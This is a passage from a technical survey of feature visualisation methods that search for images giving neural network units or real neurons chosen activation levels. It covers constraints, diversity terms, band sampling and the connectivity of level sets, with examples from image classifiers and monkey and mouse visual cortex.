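Using the pre-activation bypasses only the unit's own ReLU. For a deeper unit, ReLUs in earlier layers can still block the gradient. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows this with a function that sums the ReLU of every pixel, where pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). An all-white image maximizes this sum, but a gradient-based search never changes any pixel that starts below zero.

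A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the search can still get stuck. In another of Linse and colleagues' examples, a single pixel x gives 0.98x when it is positive and −0.1x when it is negative. Maximising from a negative start leads to black, or −1, where the value is only 0.1. A search for a target of 0.5 from a negative start also goes to −1 and stays there, even though a pixel of about 0.51 would match. So one failed search doesn't show that no matching input exists, and other starting points are worth trying.

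Linse and colleagues solve this by using ordinary ReLUs to compute the activation and leaky ones to compute the gradient. In the three-input example, with a leaky slope of 0.1 and η = 0.05, the search leaves the origin and turns the unit on after seven steps. Because the activation is computed as before, any matching input the search finds also matches in the unmodified network.

They tested the method by maximising the class outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier. After 500 steps, the average activation was about 330, compared with about 300 using the ordinary gradient. But when they set the slope far too high, animal-like faces appeared in images for unrelated classes such as "poncho", so changing the gradient can add content to the image. One implementation, *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, limits the change to the first 16 steps of the search.

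### Constraints and what they add

Researchers add constraints to the search to get usable images. Even the three-input unit shows how these constraints affect the result. All the searches below start at the origin with a target of 3.

| Constraint | Result | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.52, −0.76, 0.38) | 3 |
| Each input must stay between 0 and 2 | (1.88, 0, 0.47) | 3 |
| Penalty of x₁² + x₂² + x₃² added to the loss | (1.28, −0.64, 0.32) | 2.36 |
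| Changes to x₁ slowed to a quarter | (0.89, −1.78, 0.89) | 3 |

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the search resets any value that goes outside this range. In the example, x₂ ends at exactly 0 because it reached the limit of the range. Someone who saw only the result might think the activation requires x₂ to be 0. In an image, the same effect can produce areas of pure black or white.

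Cadena and colleagues fixed the norm of each image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) at half the average for natural image patches. They chose half because the synthetic patterns tended to fill only the centre of the patch. Fixing the norm largely fixes the contrast, so the results can't show whether the unit tolerates changes in contrast. A fixed norm can also make a target activation unreachable. For example, no input with a norm below about 1.75 gives the three-input unit an activation of 3.

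A penalty pulls the search away from the target. In the example, the activation ends at 2.36, well outside a tolerance of 0.1. The penalty also makes searches from different starting points end at the same input, so a search from (0, 4, 0) now ends at (1.28, −0.64, 0.32) too. Mahendran and Vedaldi give the matching loss an adjustable weight relative to the penalties. A larger weight brings the activation closer to the target but may make the image look less natural.

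Many penalties are meant to reduce high-frequency noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image after every step. Both also suppress real edges. If a unit detects fine texture, either remedy may remove the feature the researcher is looking for.

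The search can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which favours images that still produce the desired activation after these changes. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, followed by further shifts of up to 8 pixels, and rotations of up to 5 degrees. If the resulting images tolerate a 5-degree rotation, the search may have selected them for that tolerance.

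Such constraints can also greatly lower the activation. In Linse and colleagues' experiment with the ordinary gradient, weak blurring and small rotations reduced the average activation after 500 steps from about 300 to about 100. A target of half the unconstrained maximum would not be reached in that many steps. A researcher who sets the target as a fraction of the maximum should therefore measure the maximum under the same constraints.

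**Searching in frequencies.** A search can change the strengths and positions of the wave patterns that add up to the image, instead of changing pixels directly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses this method to suppress high-frequency noise, and notes that it may change which solution a search ends at. The last row of the table shows a simple version of this effect, where slowing the changes to x₁ leads to a different point on the same level set.

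*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) goes further by fixing the strength of every wave at its average over a set of natural images. The search can change only the waves' positions, which halves the number of values to adjust. All the results have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, whatever the unit detects. The search can't produce a plain striped pattern, for example, because the energy of such a pattern is concentrated in very few waves.

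**Learned models of images.** Cadena and colleagues added a term that rewards images that a separately trained model rates as likely to be natural. They set its weight by looking at the results, so their judgement of what looked right also influenced the images.

An image generator constrains the search more strictly. The search changes the generator's short input code instead of the pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), the gradient passes from the unit back through the image to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Wang and Ponce matched target values in the same way, using a generator with codes of 4,096 numbers. *NeuroVolve* (2025) searched for images with chosen levels of predicted response in human brain regions, using a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise.

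A generator can produce only some images, and it adds objects, backgrounds and lighting that the unit may not need. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the generator and which from the network under study. Repeating the search with a different generator can help separate the two sources.

For a first search, I would rather

 use the weakest constraint that gives a recognisable image, since stronger ones add more that has nothing to do with the unit.

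### Matching the firing rates of neurons in monkey visual cortex

Kindel and colleagues applied this kind of search to neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They used existing recordings from other researchers, who had shown anaesthetised animals each of 270 natural images 20 times. For each recording session, they trained a convolutional network to predict every neuron's average firing rate from the image. They used 37 neurons to design the network and the other 355 to evaluate it. Some of those counted as neurons were small clusters of cells that the electrodes could not separate.

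The journal version, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2019), reports an average correlation of 0.49 between predicted and measured rates on images held out from training. Adjusting for the noise in the recordings raises this to 0.56.

To find matching images, Kindel and colleagues started from white noise and changed the pixels until the predicted firing rate approached the target. They did this at several targets for each of four example cells, but did not say how close the predicted rate had to be. The network predicted these cells' firing rates unusually well, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.91.

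The images for cell A showed a spot with a contrasting surround, and those for cell B showed a small patch of stripes. Neuroscientists already knew of both types of cell, which is some evidence that the method works. The images for cells C and D showed more abstract patterns that were not confined to one place. In 2017 Kindel and colleagues presented these as newly identified types of cell, but in the 2019 version they said only that the cells appeared to respond to more abstract features.

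That caution is justified because Kindel and colleagues did not test the images on the animals. The images produce matching activations in the fitted network, but the real neurons might respond to them differently. Each network learned from only about 178 natural images, and a search that starts from white noise can easily end at an image unlike any of them. The high correlations also come from natural images, so they don't settle whether the neurons would respond to these images as the network predicts. Earlier research supports the result for cells A and B, but there is no such support for C and D. Kindel and colleagues proposed recording neurons' responses to images made this way as a next step.

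## Searching for several images at once and keeping them different

A single matching image shows that the unit can reach the target activation, but not which changes to the image don't affect that activation. Finding those changes requires several images that differ from one another. The simplest way to get them is to run the same search many times from different random starts.

Repeated searches that maximise the activation tend to return nearly identical images, as they mostly did for Erhan and colleagues. For example, the earlier unit with the activation 10 − x₁² − 0.01x₂² has a single peak, so every search would end at (0, 0).

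When the search aims for a fixed activation, random starts give different images, but most of the difference is noise left over from the starts. Stronger constraints remove this noise but can also remove the other differences, as the penalty did for the three-input unit.

Differences between runs may also mean very little. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) maximised the activations of channels inside Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. For one channel, the searches produced butterfly-like shapes at one step of the noise removal, but at two others they produced only noise that changed with the random seed. The activation peaked at 11.7, far above the channel's normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, so the search did activate the channel.

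### Starting from clusters of real images

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) chose the starting points instead of drawing them at random. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They used the activations in the unit's layer to place these images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together, and divided the map into groups with a standard clustering method. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre into one blurred picture, then searched from that picture for an image that maximised the unit's activation.

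For the output unit for "grocery store", this gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront. For hidden units in the first two layers, the images for a unit hardly differed. From the third layer on they differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and type of objects. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the real images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it detects "something underwater", but they also thought impure clusters might have caused the blend.

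The starting image only weakly influences where the search ends, though. For one hidden unit, searches that began from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. For the bell pepper output unit, searches that began from stuffed or cut peppers ended at whole ones. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common that most starting points lead to them. The researchers tried penalising the search for moving away from its starting image, but early tests showed no improvement.

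The method also can't determine how many kinds of image a unit responds to, because the researcher sets the number of clusters. It starts only from kinds of image already in the dataset.

### Rewarding the images for being different

Later methods search for a whole batch of images together and make their differences part of the objective. For a target c, the loss could be

L = Σ (f(xᵢ) − c)² − λD(x₁, …, xₙ).

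The first part pulls every image towards the target activation. The diversity term D grows as the images move apart, and λ is its weight. If λ is too small, the search returns near-copies, and if it is too large, the search moves the images further apart even when that makes them miss the target.

Suppose we search for two inputs that give the unit 10 − x₁² − 0.01x₂² an activation of 9. The two furthest apart are (0, −10) and (0, 10), at a distance of 20. For the unit 10 − x₁² − x₂², no two such inputs are more than 2 apart. The distance between the inputs that the search finds is therefore a rough measure of how much inputs can differ and still give the unit the same activation.

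The result depends on how the researcher measures distance. The simplest choice is to compare pixels. If a row of six pixels contains the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), moving them one place gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which is as far from the original as possible when values range from 0 to 1. Pixel distance therefore suits a search for units that ignore the position of stripes, but it works less well for photographs of objects, because moving a finely striped shirt by one stripe can produce a larger distance than replacing a grey cat with a grey dog.

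Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán found pixel distances too sensitive to small changes, so they passed each image through an encoder, the first part of a trained classifier, and compared the resulting 4,096 activations. They also tried the simpler method of comparing the short codes they fed to their image generator. This produced images with large white spots, probably because the search could push the codes to extreme values.

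Cadena and colleagues measured the distance between images using activations in the layer just before the unit. This favours differences that the layer represents but that don't change the unit's activation. But a change that earlier layers discard adds nothing to the distance. If those layers drop some colour information, for example, nothing pushes the search to vary it, even though the unit must be invariant to it.

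*Feature Visualization* borrowed its distance between images from artistic style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. For each pair of channels, this distance multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products over the whole image. Two images count as different if these totals differ. Sliding a texture sideways hardly changes the totals because they ignore location, so this term does little to help the search show that a unit ignores position. It is better at finding images with different contents. One unit's images showed several types of ball, and another's showed cats, foxes and cars.

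*Feature Visualization* also says that the diversity term can add unrelated things to the images, such as eyes, and that little was understood about which form of the term works best.

### The smallest distance or the average

With more than two images, the researcher also has to combine the distances between pairs into one number. Cadena and colleagues used the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. They warn that maximising the average distance can leave the images in two clumps.

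Their example is a unit that responds to stripes in any position. As the stripes slide sideways, they eventually return to where they began, so the solutions form a ring. The table below gives the scores for six images spread evenly around a ring of radius 1, for two clumps of three on opposite sides of the ring, and for six images along a line of length 1. The solutions might form a line if a unit responds equally to objects of any size between two limits.

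| Arrangement of six images | Smallest distance | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, evenly spread | 1 | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| Ring, two clumps | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Line, evenly spread | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Line, two clumps | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the ring, the average distance is larger for the even spread, but the average squared distance is the same for both arrangements, so a search that maximises it need not break up the clumps. On the line, both averages are larger for the clumps. Only the smallest distance is larger for the even spread in both cases, because it is zero as soon as two images coincide.

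The tie occurs because the sum of squared distances between all pairs equals the number of images times the sum of their squared distances from their common average. The sum therefore grows as the images get farther from that average, whether or not two of them are the same.

Work outside feature visualisation has encountered the same problem. *brat* (2025), a method for analysing brain scans, notes that an average based on the angles between feature vectors can score two clusters as highly as an even spread. It instead uses a determinant, a single number computed from the table of similarities between all the items. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if they are identical. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee et al., 2026) proposes a determinant for image generation because a sum over pairs responds only weakly when a whole batch varies along a few directions.

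A determinant would need adjustment before it could replace the smallest distance here, because an unadjusted determinant is zero whenever one item is a weighted sum of the others. Stripes in any position are a weighted sum of the same stripes in two positions, so the determinant for six sets of stripes would be zero however well they were spread.

### Complex cells as a test case

Cadena and colleagues designed their search with simple and complex cells in mind. Both respond only to stripes of a certain width and direction, but a complex cell responds regardless of the stripes' position, a property neuroscientists call phase invariance.

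The standard model of a complex cell has two filters for the same stripes, offset by a quarter of a cycle. The cell squares their outputs and adds them. If stripes at phase φ give outputs of cos φ and sin φ, the total is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 for every φ. In this ideal case every phase is a maximum, and random restarts may well find many of them.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell pools several simple cells with different preferred phases. Unless those simple cells are perfectly balanced, the complex cell's response varies slightly with phase and peaks at one phase, where restarts tend to end.

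The search starts from a batch of white-noise images and maximises

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term adds up the activations. The second is the score from the separately trained model that rates how natural each image looks, with a fixed weight of 0.0005. The third is the smallest distance between any two images. No term sets a target activation, so the images end up near the unit's maximum. To search at a chosen level, one would replace the first term with the squared difference between the activations and that level.

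The results then depend on λ. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values for each unit, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest one that left the average activation above a threshold. They set the threshold at 80% of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90% for trained networks, partly by looking at the images.

For an imperfect simulated complex cell, four of the six images showed the single best phase when the diversity term was left out. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over the whole cycle. With larger values of λ, the activation dropped and some images did not suit the cell. The curve of activation against diversity was clearly different for a simulated simple cell, so the method can be used to distinguish the two types.

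### Invariances in two image classifiers

Cadena and colleagues then applied the search to early and middle layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In one layer of 256 channels, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between two images at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold, while lowering the average activation by no more than 10%.

The size of these gains is hard to interpret because each is relative to the same unit's result without the diversity term. Suppose the term raises the smallest distance between images to 1. The gain is twofold if restarts alone reach 0.5, but a hundredfold if they give near-copies 0.01 apart, even though the final images are equally varied in both cases. The twofold minimum is more informative because it means that restarts missed a good deal of variety for every unit in the layer.

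To check how much of this tolerance comes from the network's architecture alone, they repeated the search on a network with the same layers but random weights. The images found for its units gained much less diversity for the same loss of activation, so most of the tolerance seems to come from training.

The images suggested two kinds of unit. One unit, which Cadena and colleagues call a texture detector, responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. Its response depended on the spacing and colour of the grid lines, but not on their position or direction, or on the background colour. Another unit, which they call a shape detector, responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view. The shape had to be in that place, but it could vary somewhat in size and colour.

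They devised one test for texture detectors and another for shape detectors. For texture, they made an image twice as wide and high as the unit's field of view and optimised it so that crops from anywhere in it would activate the unit. A texture detector responds to these crops about as strongly as to its own six images, while a shape detector responds much less. For shape, they averaged the six images in pairs, which gives 15 new images, and restored the original contrast. Shape detectors kept responding to the averages, but averaging spoiled the pattern for texture detectors.

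A complex cell passes both tests, because averaging two sets of stripes with the same width and direction gives the same stripes at an intermediate position, unless the two sets cancel out. In VGG-19, however, units that scored high on one test tended to score low on the other.

Early units in ResNet-50, another classifier with comparable accuracy on ImageNet, reached less diversity at the 90% threshold than those in VGG-19. Almost none behaved like texture detectors, although many tolerated small local changes. ResNet-50 has connections that skip over layers and VGG-19 doesn't, but the networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause. It does show that networks with similar accuracy can have different invariances. Both networks are now old, and the result is best read as applying only to them.

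### Sampling a band of activations

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán treat the activation as a constraint rather than a term to trade off against others. The researcher picks a range from z₁ to z₂, and the search maximises the sum of squared distances between the images' encodings while keeping each image's activation in that range. An image generator keeps the results looking like photographs.

A simple penalty for missing the band would leave the images short of it, in the same way that the penalty on the three-input unit's inputs left its activation at 2.36. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for optimisation with constraints. They aim for the middle of the band, so that the images don't start out at its edge. If vᵢ is the amount by which image i falls short, the loss includes

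uᵢvᵢ + (μ/2)vᵢ².

After each round of 100 gradient steps, uᵢ increases by μvᵢ, and μ, which starts at 10, increases tenfold. The penalty on an image that stays below the goal therefore grows each round until it outweighs the reward for moving away from the other images. As printed, the algorithm's constraint covers only the lower edge of the band, so anyone repeating the method should check the upper edge separately.

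Searching for 500 images at once would mean comparing 124,750 pairs and would overload the graphics card's memory. So the method first searches for ten images, called seeds, until all ten are in the band. This took about four rounds, or four minutes on one graphics card. Each gradient step then moves the ten images away from each other and from the previous ten. The method keeps every image that is still in the band as a new sample. If a step takes an image outside the band, the penalty pushes it back on later steps. The other 490 samples needed about 85 steps; they would have needed 49 if every image had stayed in the band.

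To test this shortcut, they generated 100 images in two ways. Optimising all 100 together took about 13,000 steps. With the shortcut, the seeds took about 400 steps and the remaining 90 images took fewer than 35. They judged from the pictures that the shortcut came close to optimising all the images together.

That judgement may be a little generous. Each new image is one gradient step away from an earlier one, so the 500 samples form ten trails of about 50 images each. The trails may miss kinds of matching image that are far from every seed.

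The diversity term itself clearly contributes to the variety. When all the searches started from the same random code, the images were almost alike without the term and visibly more varied with it.

### Scores, and a unit that changes with the target

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared their samples with those from PPGN, a 2017 method that takes random steps through an image generator's codes. For each of three output units of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they measured the average distance between the encodings of 500 images.

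| Output unit | Band method | PPGN |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon (a thistle-like plant) | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The gains are 16% to 22%, but the comparison favours the new method because, unlike PPGN, it maximises squared distances in the same encoding used to compute the score. PPGN also gives no control over the activation, so the two sets of images were not at the same activation level. The pictures are perhaps better evidence. PPGN's images mostly showed toilet rolls alone or on a holder, while the new samples also included wrapped packs of various sizes.

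Earlier researchers had described one hidden unit in CaffeNet's last convolutional layer as a face detector. When Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled images that gave the unit an activation between 170 and 200, most were human faces. Furry dog faces appeared at activations between 260 and 300, so they concluded that the unit responds more strongly to faces with fur.

If that is right, the unit would have looked like a detector of dog faces in a search near the maximum and of human faces in a search at the lower level. A description of what a unit responds to therefore needs to include the activation level. This evidence comes from one unit and one generator, though, and the generator may have influenced which faces appeared.

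The band method can also constrain two units at once. When the samples had to activate the face unit at 260 to 300 and the toilet paper unit at 20 to 50, they had a face in the middle of the picture. Constraining two units could help separate the content that one unit requires from content that merely appears with it.

### Control, coverage and cost

The band method is the better starting point for matching a chosen activation. It applies its condition to every image, whereas Cadena and colleagues apply theirs only to the batch average. Their search also works only near the top of the unit's range.

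The smallest distance is a better choice for coverage than the band method's sum of squared distances, which scores a ring and two clumps the same. Stopping the search early may hide this weakness, because the images keep some of the variety of their random starts, but that variety doesn't come from the diversity term.

The amounts of computation are hard to compare because the two methods produce different things. Cadena and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps at each of eleven weights to get six small images per unit. The band method needed about 500 steps for 500 larger images, though each step also had to pass through a generator and an encoder. Six images are enough to cover one ring of stripe positions, but too few for a unit that tolerates changes in position, colour and size independently, since two settings of each already make eight combinations.

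One could easily combine the two approaches by keeping the band as a constraint on every image, using the smallest distance as the diversity term, and finding more seeds before growing the sample.

### Twenty images per neuron in mouse visual cortex

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how neurons in living mice respond to images, then searched for 20 varied images per neuron. Their loss penalises an image only while its predicted response is below 85% of the neuron's highest. Above that level, the search only tries to increase the smallest distance between images. They used the largest diversity weight at which every image still reached 85%.

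For some neurons the 20 images were almost identical, and for a small group they were stripes in different positions, as expected of simple and complex cells respectively. For many other neurons, one part of the image always contained the same pattern, while another part contained a texture that could shift freely. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

Cadena and colleagues had earlier applied their own search to a network that predicts responses in monkey visual cortex. They found only simple and complex cells and concluded that other major invariances were unlikely there. The mouse result makes the absence of other types in one fitted network seem weaker evidence than it did in 2018, though it doesn't refute their conclusion, since the species differ.

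Ding and colleagues also showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, somewhat less than the predicted 85%. As a control, they made random changes to the best image that were smaller than its differences from the varied images. The neurons responded to these controls only 55% as strongly as to the varied images. So the neurons tolerate particular changes to the best image, and closeness to it does not by itself explain their responses to the varied images.

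A second test supports the division into two parts. Images in which the texture could shift everywhere produced 31% of the response that the varied images did, compared with 86% when one part stayed fixed.

The results did not depend heavily on the choice of distance. When the search compared the predicted responses of the whole population of neurons instead of pixels, each neuron's new images still resembled its original ones more than they resembled another neuron's. The same was true when the search started from pure noise.

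Real photographs would have been a poor substitute because only 0.006% of 41 million natural image patches reached the 85% level in the model, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches.

### Variety from sampling instead of repulsion

Some recent work on feature visualisation has no diversity term to push the images apart. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* extends activation maximisation to vision transformers without one. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce images that strongly activate the unit.

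Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, get variety by drawing random samples. Their method favours images in proportion to

p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where p(x) is how likely a diffusion model is to produce the image and β sets how strongly the activation counts. The diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, computes the unit's activation on it and nudges the picture in the direction that raises the activation. Different starting noise gives different images. A larger β gives a higher average activation, but single images still vary.

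They applied this to features that resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder in the vision model DINOv3. For 100 random features, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for the magnitude-constrained search described earlier. Four near-copies of a clear picture would also score well, so these ratings don't measure coverage.

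Random sampling tends to miss rare kinds of images. Suppose 99% of the natural-looking images at some activation show dogs and 1% show cars. Four random samples will all show dogs about 96% of the time, while a diversity term would push the search toward cars. But random sampling gives a better idea of what the unit usually responds to.

Zhou and colleagues also object to accepting every image above a threshold. Most of the accepted images then lie only just above it, so a slightly higher threshold can replace many of them and change the apparent meaning of the feature. The objection is weaker for a narrow band, where the images are meant to have similar activations. But it is still a reason to repeat the search at several levels, since the images can differ between them. For one of their features, images at low activations showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, while images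 at high activations showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. The face unit in CaffeNet, a much older network, showed a similar pattern.

Sampling this way is slow. Each image took 96 seconds on an H100, a powerful graphics card, so 500 images would take more than 13 hours. DEXTER's prompts seem to be a poor alternative for hidden features. In Zhou and colleagues' test on one feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

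In another experiment, they added a second goal to the search, which was to match a text description of a great white shark underwater. As they increased this goal's weight, the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A diversity term is also a second goal. The images it produces may all match the target activation, but some of their content is there because it made them different. Distinguishing that content from what the activation requires takes separate checks.

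## Tracing the whole family of matching images and measuring its shape

Even a well-spread batch of matching images doesn't show whether the images in between would match too, or whether all the matching images belong to one continuous family.

Mixing two of the images rarely answers this. An ideal complex cell, for example, responds equally to its stripes in any position. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, point out that averaging two sets of stripes half a cycle apart gives a flat image, which doesn't drive the cell strongly. The matching images form a circle with the flat image at its centre.

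Using more images narrows the gaps. With six images spread evenly round the circle, averaging two neighbours gives stripes with 87% of the contrast and 75% of the activation. With twenty, the average gives 98% of the activation. But a unit that tolerates changes in both position and direction would need about 20 × 20 = 400 images for similar coverage.

One way around this is to measure the family's size and shape from samples instead of trying to cover all of it. The other is to train a small network that can produce any member on demand.

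### Measuring distances from a peak

Wang and Ponce took the first approach. For each unit, they searched for an image that maximises the activation, I*, and then looked for images with a chosen activation c by minimising

|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I*).

Here z is the code that goes into the image generator G, and f(G(z)) is the unit's activation on the resulting image. D measures the distance between that image and I* by comparing their activations in another trained network, which follows human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. Only the part of the image inside the unit's receptive field counts. With β = 5 the search looks for the matching image closest to I*, and with β = −5 for the one furthest away.

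Adding a distance term to a squared gap would push the activation off target, as the penalties described earlier do. With the absolute gap, the image can stay on the level set as long as the activation changes faster than the weighted distance. This depends on the unit's scale, so the distance term could still move the image off the level set if the unit's activations are very small.

The starting point matters as much as β. A local search starts from I*, a summit in the landscape picture, goes down to the right height, and then moves along that contour. A global search starts from a random code and may end on the slopes of a different mountain.

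Wang and Ponce ran these searches on a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which makes a network less sensitive to small input changes designed to cause errors. They chose 60 units in each of six layers and 11 activation levels per unit. At each level they ran five kinds of search: local nearest, local furthest, global furthest, and a local and a global search with β = 0. With 40 repeats of each, this came to 792,000 searches.

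In every layer, the global searches ended further from I* on average than the local searches for the furthest image. The ratio of global to local distance averaged 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and was larger in later ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets are generally not connected, and that the peaks of units in later layers are more isolated from one another.

They also compared the distances to the furthest and nearest matches that the local searches found, to measure the shape of a single peak. At an activation of 9, the ratio of these distances is 10 for the earlier unit 10 − x₁² − 0.01x₂² and 1 for 10 − x₁² − x₂². In the last layer before the classifier's output, the ratio averaged only 1.77. If the peak is roughly quadratic, the activation curves downwards about three times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The ratios in the middle layers were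 much larger, so images can change a lot in some directions while those units' activations fall only a little.

Wang and Ponce therefore describe a late unit as roughly a radial basis function, meaning its activation depends only on the distance from a central image. They limit this description to the area around one peak, because images from the global searches didn't follow the same curve. If the local searches stopped before finding the furthest match, the measured ratio would be too low and the peak would look rounder than it is.

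### Separate pieces or a stuck search

The conclusion that the level sets are disconnected depends on Wang and Ponce's explicit assumption that a gradient-based search could reach every point in a connected level set. This assumption is doubtful.

On a long, narrow hill with its summit nearer to one end, a single unbroken contour might run 2 units from the summit at the near end and 3 units at the far end. A search for the point on the contour furthest from the summit will stay at the near end if it gets there, because moving either way along the contour would at first bring it closer to the summit. If the local searches stop at the near end and the global ones at the far end, the ratio of the global distance to the local one is 1.5, about the same as in the middle layers.

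A more direct test is to try to build a path between two images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, did this for pairs of images that CaffeNet puts in the same class. They drew a straight line between each pair. If the line left the class, they made the smallest change that would bring its midpoint back into the class, then repeated the process between the new point and each image. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. In the first, both images were photographs. In the second, one was a photograph from another class, and in the third, one was random noise, altered in both cases so that the network put it in the same class as the other image. They found a path within the class for every pair.

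Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, walk from one image towards another while keeping the network's confidence in the original class nearly constant. If Δ is the difference between the destination and the current image, and g is the gradient, each step follows

Δ − g (Δ · g) / ‖g‖².

This removes the part of Δ that would change the confidence. Since the level set may be curved, a small correction then raises the confidence again.

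The same steps work for a unit's activation, for example on the circle where 10 − x₁² − x₂² equals 9. For a walk from (1, 0) towards (0, 1), Δ is (−1, 1), and removing the part along the gradient leaves (0, 1). A tenth of that step leads to (1, 0.1), where the activation is 8.99, and a small correction restores it to 9. But for a walk from (1, 0) towards (−1, 0), Δ lies entirely along the gradient, so the subtraction leaves no step to take. The walk fails even though half the circle connects the two points, so a failed walk doesn't prove that two inputs are disconnected.

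Balasubramanian and colleagues started from about 1,000 photographs and gradually changed each one towards five photographs of other classes. One goose photograph ended up looking like a Scottish terrier, while the network stayed confident throughout that it was a goose. The network usually also stayed confident along the straight line between the starting and final images. The average confidence in the original class along these lines was 0.96 for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 0.93 for an adversarially trained one similar to the network Wang and Ponce used.

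Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, also start with a straight line between two images of the same class. They find the point on the line where the network does worst, improve it by moving only at right angles to the line, and route the path through the improved point. Repeating this on the two halves removes any smaller barriers. They found a path in every case they tested, including one with four straight segments between synthetic images in a network with random weights.

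Training can't explain a path in an untrained network, so Vrabel and colleagues suggest that such connections come from high-dimensional geometry. If we divide a 150,528-dimensional input space into small cubes, each cube shares a face with 301,056 others. Even if only one neighbour in a thousand gives a similar output, a path can continue from each cube in about 300 ways. They offer this as a conjecture because their argument treats the outputs of neighbouring cubes as independent, which they are not.

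*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows that, under its theorems' conditions, the inputs a network assigns to one class must form a connected region if no layer is wider than the input. A layer one unit wider than the input is enough to allow separate regions. In an experiment with two-dimensional inputs, a network with two hidden units produced connected regions, while one with three could produce disconnected ones. The guarantee doesn't cover ResNet-50, because its first layer outputs over 800,000 numbers for an input image of 150,528 numbers.

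The path-finding studies all looked at the images for which a class output is high enough, and none tested the level set of a hidden unit. A region like the one they studied can be connected even when its boundary is not. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 − (r − 3)², where r is the distance from the origin in a plane. The inputs that give at least 9 form one ring, from r = 2 to r = 4. The inputs that give exactly 9 form two separate circles, the inner and outer edges of that ring.

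Wang and Ponce also considered only images that their generator can produce. A level set that is in separate pieces among those images might be connected in the space of all possible images, because matching images that the generator cannot produce could join the pieces.

In later work, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the firing of neurons in monkeys to guide searches in two generators at once, one that makes texture-like pictures and one that makes realistic pictures of objects. For one group of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the texture search led to a brown curved surface and the object search led to a bird-like creature on grass. The firing rates were comparable, and the bird's neck had a curved edge similar to the one in the texture. Either generator alone would have revealed only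 part of what drives the cells, although these searches maximised firing instead of matching a target.

So the 792,000 searches are good evidence that searching from one peak misses many matching images, but not that those images lie on separate pieces of the level set. A stronger test would be to try to connect the end points of a local and a global search for the same unit, using one of the path-finding methods and only images the generator can produce. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence of separate pieces if the same method had succeeded on level sets known to be connected.

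### Contours on a two-dimensional map

In two dimensions, we can trace a level set completely instead of sampling it. Wang and Ponce did this for neurons in three areas of monkey visual cortex. They first used a neuron's firing rate to guide a search for an image that strongly excited it. They then took the three main directions in which the image codes had changed during the search and used them to build a curved, two-dimensional grid of images around the result. After showing these images to the monkey, they interpolated between the recorded firing rates and drew contours at 21 levels.

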